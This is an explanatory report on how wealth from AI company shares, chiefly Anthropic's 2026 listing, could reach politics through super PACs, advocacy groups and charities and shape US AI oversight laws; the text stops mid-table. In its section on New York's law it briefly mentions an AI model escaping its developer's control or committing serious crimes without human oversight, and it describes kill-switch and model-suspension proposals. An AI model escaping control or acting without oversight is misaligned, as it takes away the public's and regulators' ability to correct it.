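# How wealth from AI company shares could change the politics of AI oversight

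## Why does it matter for AI oversight who gets rich from AI?

AI oversight is the laws, regulators, outside tests and disclosure duties that let the public check what AI companies do. In the United States, most of it is new or still in draft. It applies mainly to frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Shares in these companies have made founders, staff, investors and a few charities very rich while legislators have argued about how to regulate the companies. American law lets rich people spend as much as they like on influencing elections, so the owners of AI companies may end up with a large say in the rules for those companies.

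People who get rich from AI disagree about what the rules should be. Industry-aligned donors give money to get lighter rules or a single national set of them, while safety-minded donors, some of whom work at the labs they want to restrain, give to get stricter rules on advanced AI. The two camps funded rival networks of political committees in the 2026 midterm elections. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that works to reduce the influence of money in politics, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that such spending "really helps shape who is at the table" when legislators write a new law.

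Some senators already treat AI wealth and AI rules as one subject. In a November letter to the two contenders for Senate majority leader, Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, listed "even more massive concentrations of wealth" as a worry alongside war, blackouts and terrorism. One of the contenders, Chris Van Hollen, replied with his own plan, based on the premise that the American people, rather than a handful of tech leaders, should decide how AI develops (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

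### What the disputes are about in late 2026

The states moved first. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect either at the start of 2027 or later that year, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). All three work through disclosure. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the features they share. In a safety framework, a developer explains how it will look for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them.

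New York's AI safety law is narrow. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Those developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The law is aimed at catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or badly hurt more than fifty people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. To meet the definition, a model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. The incident reports go to state officials but are exempt from the public records law, so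 citizens will have to rely on those officials to assess them well.

The state is still building the staff to do that. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for its new AI office only in September, and also raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the state's attorney general added an enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

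Before signing the act, Hochul pressed legislators to soften its reporting duties and cut its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) found that Leading the Future, the main industry-aligned network, supported the law after those changes but still opposed a legislator who had backed the stronger version. Few of those involved now argue for having no rules, and much of the dispute is over details like these, which most voters never hear about.

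The widest dispute is over pre-emption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. AI companies and their backers argue that fifty different sets of rules would slow development and help China. Congress has so far refused to override state laws without federal rules to replace them, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip one such provision from a bill (The Next Web, *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms*, 2026). Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, nonetheless told CNBC in July that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". The head of Public First Action, the main safety-minded network, also told CNBC that pre-emption would be natural if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach. The two sides mostly disagree about how strong a federal law has to be before it replaces state laws.

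The Trump administration has meanwhile challenged a state AI law in court. President Trump's 2025 executive order on state AI laws named only one, a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join a suit against that law by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, arguing that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument is about race and sex, so a victory would not obviously endanger the New York and California laws, which deal with catastrophes.

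The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. It grew out of a broader draft they released in June, which would have blocked state rules for three years in exchange for federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would require independent audits and scale its duties to the size of the developer, according to Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. It would also stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, third-party auditing and the reporting of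 catastrophic incidents, according to PolicyRisk's bill summary. The state laws cover these same subjects. States would keep their powers to protect minors and to enforce general law.

Outside testing raises the question of who oversees the evaluators. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could be paid by the lab they examine, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the main objection came from Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who argued that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price. Van Hollen wants independent evaluation to be mandatory. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in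 separate Senate talks, wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

Then there is the power to block a model, where the proposals differ chiefly over who has to go to court:

- The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in the face of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, and a final one would generally last up to 90 days, with renewals.
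- The Senate negotiators would let the government block a release and leave the company to challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, drew these terms from a Reuters report that relied on unnamed aides and a lobbyist, and in mid-September no text was public.
- Anthropic's draft would make the Commerce Department petition a court and prove its case before it could block anything, and would bar every other agency from suspending a model.
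- Another bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reported.

Timing matters because a model can do harm while lawyers argue. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today, and saw this as business interests prevailing over safety concerns. Anthropic told legislators that it would rewrite the pre-emption wording, which it called "not precise enough".

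None of these federal proposals had become law by late November, and bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats take control of both chambers that day. According to Hickenlooper, they will hold at most 56 Senate seats. Most Senate legislation needs 60 votes, so a federal AI law will still require Republican votes, as well as President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

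### How shares turn into money

Most of the new AI wealth began as equity, which means ownership of a company through shares or rights to shares. Liquidity is the ability to turn equity into cash, either through a stock market listing or a sale the company arranges for its staff and early investors.

Suppose an employee holds 10,000 shares in a private lab, and investors in the latest funding round paid $200 a share. The holding is worth $2 million on paper, but the shares have no public market, and private companies commonly restrict sales to outsiders. Unless the company arranges a sale, the employee cannot use the $2 million to buy a house or fund a campaign. Suppose the company then lists its shares and they open at $300. The holding is now worth $3 million, but the employee must wait for the end of the lock-up, a period after a listing, often about six months, when insiders may not sell.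 If the price has fallen to $240 by then, the employee can sell everything for $2.4 million before tax. News reports of AI fortunes usually give the paper figure, but the date and price at which people can sell matter more for politics.

### The legal routes into politics

American law treats a political gift very differently depending on where it goes.

| Route | What it can pay for | Limit per donor | Tax deduction | Public record of donors |
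|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to a federal candidate | The campaign itself | $3,500 per election | No | Yes, above $200 |
| Super PAC | Election spending that it does not coordinate with candidates | None | No | Yes |
| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Unlimited lobbying and some election work | None | No | Usually none |
| 501(c)(3) charity | Research, education and limited lobbying, but no campaigning | None | Yes | Usually none |
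| Donor-advised fund | Later grants to charities, on the donor's advice | None | Yes, when the money goes in | Usually none |

The Federal Election Commission, the agency in charge of federal campaign finance law, set a limit of $3,500 per election on what one person can give a candidate in 2025 and 2026. Primary and general elections count separately, so the total over a campaign can reach $7,000. That is a trivial sum to someone with a fortune in AI shares, so the ways of giving that have no limit matter much more.

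Two court rulings in 2010 opened the largest of them. Individuals had been free to spend their own money on independent political messages since *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976, but corporations and unions had not. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on independent spending by corporations, and its reasoning covered unions too. The majority held that spending a candidate does not control cannot corrupt that candidate, or appear to, in the way a direct gift can. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission*, a federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that if independent spending does not corrupt, neither does a gift to a group that does nothing else. The court struck down the $5,000 annual limit on such gifts, and this ruling gave rise to the super PAC. A lab's founder could buy advertisements alone before 2010, but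 can now also pool unlimited money with investors, colleagues and companies, and hire professionals to spend it in dozens of races.

The courts left in place the limits on gifts to candidates, the ban on direct corporate gifts to federal candidates, and the disclosure rules. The disclosure rules have a well-known gap, because a 501(c)(4) group may give to a super PAC, and the public record then lists the group but not its donors. CNBC found that Public First Action, a nonprofit with several political committees, does not disclose its donors, although Anthropic chose to announce its own gift.

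### From a fortune to a law

AI wealth can change AI oversight only if people own it, can sell it, give some of it away, and direct part of their gifts to politics or policy rather than, say, hospitals. Each step shrinks the sum, but the starting figure can be so large that small percentages still matter. If shareholders owned $100 billion of AI equity, could sell half of it within a year, gave away 2 per cent of what they could sell and directed a tenth of their gifts to politics, $100 million would go to politics. If they gave away 4 per cent instead, they would roughly match the combined total for the two biggest AI political networks, which reported raising a little over $200 million by the summer of 2026.

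The donors' aims determine which policies that money supports. One stock market listing can enrich both an investor who wants a light national standard and an engineer who wants the government to license models, and either may still hold shares whose price depends on the rules. The money then has to change what legislators do, which is not guaranteed. Katie Harbath, a consultant who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that the 2026 spending was "a real experiment" in whether such money can sway elections. The effect also has to last, so a donor who can pay for only one election may win a vote but later lose the policy. Congress can amend a law, a regulator can neglect it, and a three-year pre-emption clause like the one in the June draft would reopen the same dispute within one presidential term.

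Political donations can succeed in changing the law and still be an illegitimate way to make it. A common concern is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its rules or its regulator to its own benefit. This concern applies most directly to donors aligned with the industry. It also applies to donors who prioritise safety, because strict rules can favour the companies best able to afford compliance, and because a few rich people would still be choosing the rules.

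## Who holds the new AI wealth, and when can they spend it?

Anthropic's ownership is better documented than any other frontier lab's. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI lab to list on a stock market, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The law requires a company making an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, to publish a prospectus that names its largest shareholders and explains when insiders may sell. OpenAI is still private, and Elon Musk's AI business is now a division of SpaceX, so estimates of their owners' holdings are rougher.

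### What the listing raised

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and, in its closing announcement, gave the total raised as $119.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The offering began as 980 million shares, worth $81.3 billion. The banks running it then used their option to buy another 147 million, which took it to $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also bought $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale at the same price. News reports of the sum raised range from $81 billion to almost $120 billion, depending on which of these shares they counted. Reports of $107 billion included the private sale but left out the banks' extra shares.

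Almost all of the money from Anthropic's IPO went to the company. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after costs, and its contracts, nearly all for computing, require it to pay about $70.7 billion in the year from September 30, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million shares, for about $2 billion. The seven co-founders seem to have been the only sellers, since each sold about 3.38 million shares, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which adds up to the same total. Each founder therefore already has about $280 million in cash, before tax.

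### What a founder's stake is worth

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold nearly equal stakes. Each had between 232 and 244 million shares before the listing, and together they had about 1.69 billion, or roughly a tenth of the company, according to prospectus figures cited in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not in the ownership table, so the size of Mann's stake is not public.

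A founder with 240 million shares would have had a stake worth $19.9 billion at the offer price of $83, when reporters valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day at $97.17 (AP, *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record*, 2026), which raised the stake to $23.3 billion and the company's reported value to $1.76 trillion. On November 28, Nolan wrote in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that the company's value had since slipped closer to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, the stake would have been worth about $13.3 billion.

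No founder lost that much, because the valuations use two different share counts. The $1.5 trillion and $1.76 trillion figures fit a count of about 18.1 billion, which includes options and other rights not yet converted into shares. The $1 trillion figure fits the 13.4 billion shares that already exist, at a price of about $75. On the first day of trading, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a value of $1.27 trillion at $96 a share, almost half a trillion dollars less than the press reported at nearly the same price. The lowest price in late November was $73.85, according to the news aggregator AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The shares fell 24 per cent from the first close to that low, while the headline valuations fell 43 per cent.

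The price then recovered, reaching about $122 on December 3. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put the company's value at nearly $2.2 trillion, using the larger share count.

| Moment in 2026 | Share price | Stake of 240 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| Last private funding round, spring | $58.90 | $14.1 billion |
| Middle of the price range proposed on November 10 | $74.00 | $17.8 billion |
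| Offer price, November 18 | $83.00 | $19.9 billion |
| First-day close, November 19 | $97.17 | $23.3 billion |
| Low in late November | $73.85 | $17.7 billion |
| During trading on December 3 | $122.14 | $29.3 billion |

Each $1 rise in the share price adds $240 million to such a stake. Between the late-November low and December 3, each founder gained more than $11 billion on paper.

Different share prices also explain most of the conflicting estimates of the founders' wealth. *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic’s IPO?* (Varghese, 2026) put their combined stock at $139 billion, which fits the offer price. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Creates $166 Billion Fortune For Seven Co-Founders* gave a figure that fits about $100 a share, roughly where the stock traded on its first afternoon. A lower estimate of nearly $18 billion per founder fits $74 a share,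 the middle of the $70 to $78 range that Nolan (2026) reported before the sale in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*.

### The founders' pledge

All seven founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity to philanthropic causes. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued the pledge at $112 billion, which is 80 per cent of 1.69 billion shares at $83 each. The pledge comes to about $100 billion at $74 a share and about $165 billion at the December 3 price.

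Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and does not specify when the founders will give or to whom. They could give through charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds, so the pledge alone does not show how much, if any, of the money will reach politics. Dario Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at the offer price, into donor-advised funds. He no longer owns those shares but still votes them.

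Founders of listed companies often hold on to their shares because selling would cost them control. This constrains Anthropic's founders less. According to Zinner, they jointly own a company that holds one special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote but no claim on profits. Each founder keeps a say over that share by retaining 2 per cent of the ordinary shares they had at the listing. The founders do not control the whole board, because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors.

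### Staff, investors and suppliers

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees hold equity worth a reported $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). If the total includes the founders' shares, the average for everyone else is nearer $18 million. A typical employee probably has less than either average, because early staff received shares when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value, and most of the workforce joined later.

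More than 400 venture investors hold shares, but no venture firm owns more than 5 per cent of the company, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Iconiq has invested more than $6 billion since 2025 and has a stake worth more than $26 billion. Sound Ventures, a much smaller firm, turned $435 million into about $7 billion. Most of that money belongs to the pension funds, endowments and rich families that invest through such firms. A venture firm's partners commonly keep 20 per cent of the profit, which at Sound Ventures would be about $1.3 billion for a few people.

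The largest outside shareholders are Amazon and Google, which, according to the prospectus, would hold 14.6 and 13.4 per cent after the listing. At $85 a share, their combined stake was worth about $316 billion, more than twice the founders' holdings. Amazon and Google's shares carry no general vote. The gains belong to the shareholders of Amazon and Alphabet, who include most people with an American pension fund as well as a few billionaires. If either company sells its stake, its managers decide what to do with the money.

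### When the shares become money

Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) took the following schedule from the prospectus. It shows the maximum number of shares that holders may sell at each stage, valued at the offer price.

| Date | Shares released | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 315 million | $26 billion |
| December 15, 2026 | 303 million | $25 billion |
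| January 5, 2027 | 303 million | $25 billion |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million | $29 billion |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million | $29 billion |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion | $141 billion |

Further releases follow each set of results until holders may sell everything, about a year after the listing.

The first release covered only directors and officers other than the founders, and current and former staff and consultants. Some Anthropic employees have therefore been free to sell since November 19, but nobody outside the company yet knows how many did. The later releases also cover other shareholders, and the published totals do not show the staff's portion separately. Pollard reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so an employee who wants to donate shares to a charity this winter may have to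 wait.

Holders may not get the prices in the table. By early February, the shares available for trading could rise from 1.1 billion to about 2.75 billion, and the release after the annual results is larger than the public offering. Heavy selling would push the price down, so people who sell first may get more per share than those who wait.

Some employees sold shares long before the listing. According to Caproasia, Anthropic let employees sell in February 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion or $380 billion, depending on the report. By late May, investors valued the company at $965 billion. Employees who sold in February gave up most of the later gain on those shares, but they had money to spend before the midterm elections, while colleagues who kept all their shares had to wait until afterward.

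### Nonprofit and public-benefit holdings

Anthropic has also set aside 846.8 million shares for a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. That is 5 per cent of the company, counting options, and would be worth about $70 billion at the offer price. When Anthropic announced the fund in October, the plan still needed shareholders' approval. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline.

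Despite its name, the fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). It could give to nonprofits or pay money directly to groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country, which removes one of the largest blocks of AI equity from the AI wealth available for politics.

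Another block of Anthropic shares belongs to a nonprofit whose name is not public. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna invested early in Anthropic, and a spokesperson told *The New York Times* that the couple moved their stake to the nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. They founded Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. It has made more than $8 billion in grants across all causes since 2014, according to Pollard.

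The OpenAI Foundation has a much larger share of its lab. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26 per cent of the business, then worth about $130 billion, and the power to appoint the company's board. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and staff and other investors held the rest. Later funding rounds have reduced those percentages. The foundation is a 501(c)(3) charity, so it cannot campaign, and it cannot sell its shares on a public market until OpenAI lists.

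### OpenAI's staff and founders

OpenAI's employees have been able to sell large amounts of stock without the company going public. In October 2025, current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. That is more than three times what Anthropic's founders received from selling shares in Anthropic's IPO, and the sale came a year earlier.

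According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the company announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed draft papers for its own listing, but that it had not decided on timing and "it may be a while". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's funding round in May had made it more valuable than OpenAI for the first time.

OpenAI has no public prospectus, so nobody can draw up a table of its individual shareholders like the one for Anthropic. Sam Altman, its chief executive and a co-founder, told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company. Greg Brockman, its president and another co-founder, holds a stake. If OpenAI goes public, its prospectus will have to list the holdings of its directors and top executives.

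### Fortunes that depend only partly on frontier models

SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, the record until Anthropic's offering. It was worth $1.96 trillion at its first trade, according to Reuters' *Anthropic hits $2 trillion market value in IPO debut; major indexes fall* (2026). In February, it had bought xAI, which makes the Grok models, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and the rest of SpaceX at $1 trillion. At those valuations, AI made up a fifth of the merged company's value, and rockets and satellite internet made up the rest. Musk, SpaceX's largest shareholder, has a separate fortune in the carmaker Tesla.

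Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the big AI developers, so its shareholders gain from heavy spending on AI whichever lab is ahead, and would lose if that spending slowed. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, owns about 3.5 per cent of the company. When Nvidia reached a value of $5 trillion in October 2025, his stake was worth around $175 billion, more than the seven Anthropic founders' combined holdings at the offer price.

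Alphabet and Meta both build frontier models, but advertising still brings in most of their revenue. Alphabet's stake in Anthropic was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, less than a twentieth of Alphabet's own value at the start of 2026. Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg would remain among the richest people in the world even if their companies stopped training new models.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, has backed OpenAI and xAI along with hundreds of other startups, many of which build products on other companies' models. Its partners earn fees on the money they manage and a portion of any profits from their investments. Their income depends more on how startups perform overall, including cryptocurrency and defence companies, than on any one AI lab.

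| Holders | Dependence on frontier models | When they can sell |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders, staff and investors | Almost total for most founders and staff, partial for investors | In stages until late 2027 |
| OpenAI's staff and investors | Almost total for most staff, partial for investors | Mainly in sales the company arranges |
| Musk and other SpaceX shareholders | Partial | On the market, once any lock-up ends |
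| Huang and other Nvidia shareholders | Strong but indirect | Now |
| Founders of Alphabet and Meta | Partial | Now |
| Partners at Andreessen Horowitz | Partial | As their funds sell investments |

These differences affect what the owners could lose from strict rules, which may influence their views of those rules. They also affect when the owners can spend money on politics. People with shares in companies that have long been publicly traded could pay for political campaigns throughout 2026, while most of Anthropic's new millionaires could not.

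### How concentrated the wealth is

At the offer price, an Anthropic founder's stake was worth about 450 times the average employee's, even on the higher estimate of what staff own. Together, the seven founders held well over half as much as the whole workforce of 5,300. The gap between AI and the rest of the economy is also wide. In the first nine months of 2026, technology billionaires among the world's 500 richest people gained $845 billion, while the average fortune of the other billionaires shrank, according to Bloomberg figures reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市造富，7位联合创始人跻身全球300大富豪* (2026).

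AI fortunes also tend to rise and fall together. Other AI shares dropped on the day Anthropic listed, as investors worried about higher interest rates, and Anthropic's own shares fell the next day in a wider technology sell-off. A long slump would shrink the fortunes of both industry-aligned and safety-minded donors. Those whose wealth is in a single lab and who have not yet been able to sell would be hurt most.

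## How much of this wealth could reach politics, and by which routes?

How much AI wealth reaches politics depends partly on tax. Suppose a donor has held $100 million of listed shares for more than a year, the shares cost almost nothing, and no lock-up applies. If the donor sold them and kept the money, federal tax would take up to 23.8 per cent of the gain, made up of a 20 per cent capital gains tax and a 3.8 per cent surtax on investment income. That would leave $76.2 million. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, would take up to another 13.3 per cent, but the sums below leave out state tax.

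### Where $100 million of shares can go

The donor could sell the shares and give the $76.2 million left after tax to a super PAC, which can spend all of it on advertising for or against candidates. Giving the shares themselves would not save any tax, because the tax code treats a gift of shares to a political organisation as a sale, according to Arnold & Porter's *Donations of Appreciated Stock to Social Welfare and Political Organizations* (2016). The super PAC would get the full $100 million, but the donor would still owe $23.8 million and have to pay it with other money. Either way, the donor would owe no gift tax and their name would be on the public record.

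A donor who gives shares to a 501(c)(4) group owes no capital gains tax on them, and the group normally pays no tax when it sells. Donors could owe gift tax until December 2015, when Congress exempted gifts to these groups (Adler & Colvin, 2016). At today's top rate of 40 per cent, the tax on a $100 million gift could have been about $40 million.

The group does owe tax if it spends money on elections. It pays the corporate rate, now 21 per cent, on the smaller of its election spending and its investment income for the year. If it sells the $100 million of shares in 2027 and spends $40 million on elections that year, it owes $8.4 million. If it waits until 2028 to spend the $40 million, it owes tax only on its 2028 investment income, such as interest. Most of Anthropic's lock-up ends during 2027, so donors could give shares, and groups could sell them, before the presidential election year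 begins.

This tax used to deter donors more. When Colvin (2004) compared the options, the group's rate was 35 per cent and the donor's was 15 per cent, so a donor who wanted the money spent on an election that year was better off selling the shares and giving cash. The group's rate is now slightly lower than the donor's, so giving shares is cheaper even if the group spends the money at once.

A 501(c)(4) group can lobby, and it can also do election work as long as that is not its primary activity, which lawyers commonly take to mean less than half of its spending. Some of these groups' money goes to super PACs. According to *Billionaires Buying Elections* (Tashman and Rice, 2025), a report for the campaign group Americans for Tax Fairness, about two dozen groups that do not disclose their donors gave super PACs more than $1 billion in the 2024 elections. Two-thirds of that money went to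 liberal-leaning committees. Since 2020, 501(c)(4) groups have not had to give donors' names even to the tax authorities, although election law can require them to name people who paid for particular advertisements.

Charitable gifts get the best tax treatment. A donor who gives shares to a 501(c)(3) charity or a donor-advised fund avoids capital gains tax and can deduct the shares' full market value, according to AASM Foundation's *Giving Securities 2026* (2026), a medical charity's guide for donors. Since January 2026, the deduction has saved the richest taxpayers at most 35 cents per dollar deducted, so a $100 million gift could cut the donor's tax bill by up to $35 million.

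The table compares each choice with selling the shares and keeping $76.2 million.

| Use of the shares | Recipient gets | Donor gives up | Cost per dollar delivered | Election spending | Donor's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale, then cash to a super PAC | $76.2 million | $76.2 million | $1.00 | Unlimited, if independent of candidates | Public |
| Shares to a super PAC | $100 million | $100 million | $1.00 | Unlimited, if independent of candidates | Public |
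| Shares to a 501(c)(4) group | $100 million | $76.2 million | $0.76 | Less than half of the group's activity | Usually secret |
| Shares to a charity or donor-advised fund | $100 million | $41.2 million | $0.41 | None | Usually secret |

The charitable figure is a best case, because a donor can deduct gifts of shares to public charities and donor-advised funds only up to 30 per cent of income in any one year, though unused deductions carry forward for five years. Someone with billions in unsold shares and a modest salary can therefore deduct little of a large gift. Each Anthropic founder, with about $280 million in income from the listing, could deduct roughly $84 million this year.

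Anthropic's staff have another reason to choose charity. Pollard reported that the company matches employees' donations of equity with its own shares and works with providers of donor-advised funds.

### What charitable money can do about AI policy

Money given to a charity or a donor-advised fund can never pay for a campaign. Most of the equity Anthropic's founders have pledged will therefore probably be unavailable for elections, unless they count gifts to 501(c)(4) groups as philanthropy.

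Charities can still affect policy, and they may do some lobbying, which tax law defines as trying to influence legislation. A charity that chooses the standard spending test can spend up to $1 million a year on lobbying, or less if the charity is small. The cap applies to each organisation separately, so a donor who wanted charities to do $10 million of lobbying in a year would have to fund at least ten.

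Many other kinds of policy work do not count as lobbying, so a charity can comment on a draft regulation, advise an agency, or publish a balanced study of a bill without using up its lobbying allowance. Such work is especially useful in AI oversight because officials still have to decide what a safety framework must contain, which incidents companies must report, and who is qualified to audit a model. A donor who cares about those details may have more influence by funding a few respected specialists than by buying television advertising.

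Specialists are also cheap compared with campaigns. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on science and technology policy, costs about $10 million a year to run. The imaginary donor's $100 million could fund an organisation of that size for a decade, and giving it could cost the donor as little as $41 million.

Charitable money can also pay for AI specialists to work in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Coefficient Giving has funded, places them as fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. According to The Next Web, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has noted that the American and British governments' AI safety institutes struggle to keep staff, and has described philanthropy as a way to fund public goods until regulators are ready. That would make up for the shortage of staff, but it would also let private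 donors help choose the experts officials rely on. Private foundations have to publish their grants, but the public may not know who is behind a grant from a donor-advised fund, because it normally appears under the name of the institution that manages the fund.

Charitable money can also take a long time to reach anyone. Private foundations must pay out at least 5 per cent of their assets a year, but donor-advised funds have no minimum. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that neither donors nor fund managers have a financial reason to hurry, because donors get the tax deduction immediately and managers earn fees on money that stays in the fund. A founder could put billions into such a fund in 2027 and have no effect on the AI laws Congress debates that year.

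### Company money

AI companies can also spend their own money on politics by funding super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups and by hiring lobbyists. Lobbying is one of the better-documented routes because lobbyists must file quarterly reports that name their clients and the sums involved.

A small expense for a frontier lab would be a very large sum in politics. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). 0.1% of what Anthropic expects to keep from its listing would be $117 million, about 50% more than all the AI super PACs spent on those races.

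Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the safety-minded network Public First on the condition that the money not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Such a condition has limited effect when a group has several donors, because the restricted gift can cover lobbying and salaries while other donors' money pays for campaigns.

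A company PAC involves much less money. It cannot donate the company's own funds, so it collects up to $5,000 a year each from shareholders and staff, mainly managers. An established PAC can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Companies use PACs mainly to get their lobbyists into fundraising events, where they meet legislators.

### Party committees after *NRSC v. FEC*

Political parties became a more attractive route on June 30, 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down federal limits on how much parties could spend in coordination with their candidates. Parties could already spend unlimited amounts independently of their candidates. The ruling, *NRSC v. FEC*, overruled a 2001 decision in which the Court had upheld the limits.

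The 2001 ruling rested partly on the danger that donors would gain undue influence over politicians. In the new case, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court held that the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent corruption, narrowly defined as gifts in exchange for official acts, or the appearance of such corruption. The government also argued that a donor could evade the limit on gifts to a candidate by sending money through the party. The Court answered that other rules already address this, because party gifts earmarked for a candidate count towards the donor's limit for that candidate and parties must disclose their donors.

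The ruling did not change how much a person may give to a party or a candidate (Covington, 2026). In 2025 and 2026, an individual could give up to $44,300 a year to the main account of a national party committee. Each party has three such committees, so a person could give one party $132,900 a year this way, plus larger sums to special accounts that pay for buildings, conventions and legal costs. Skadden's *NRSC v. FEC* (2026) predicted that parties would become more appealing to donors, but that super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups would remain popular.

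The ruling could matter more for Anthropic's thousands of newly rich employees than for its founders. If 1,000 of them each gave the maximum to one party's main accounts, the party would receive about $133 million a year and could coordinate with its candidates on how to spend it, which super PACs may not do. But a party has many priorities, and its leaders might spend the money without changing their position on AI.

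### The $37 billion estimate

The best-known estimate of future AI philanthropy is in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026). Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, added up three pools of charitable wealth, using company valuations from May 2026.

| Pool | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26 per cent of $850 billion | About $220 billion |
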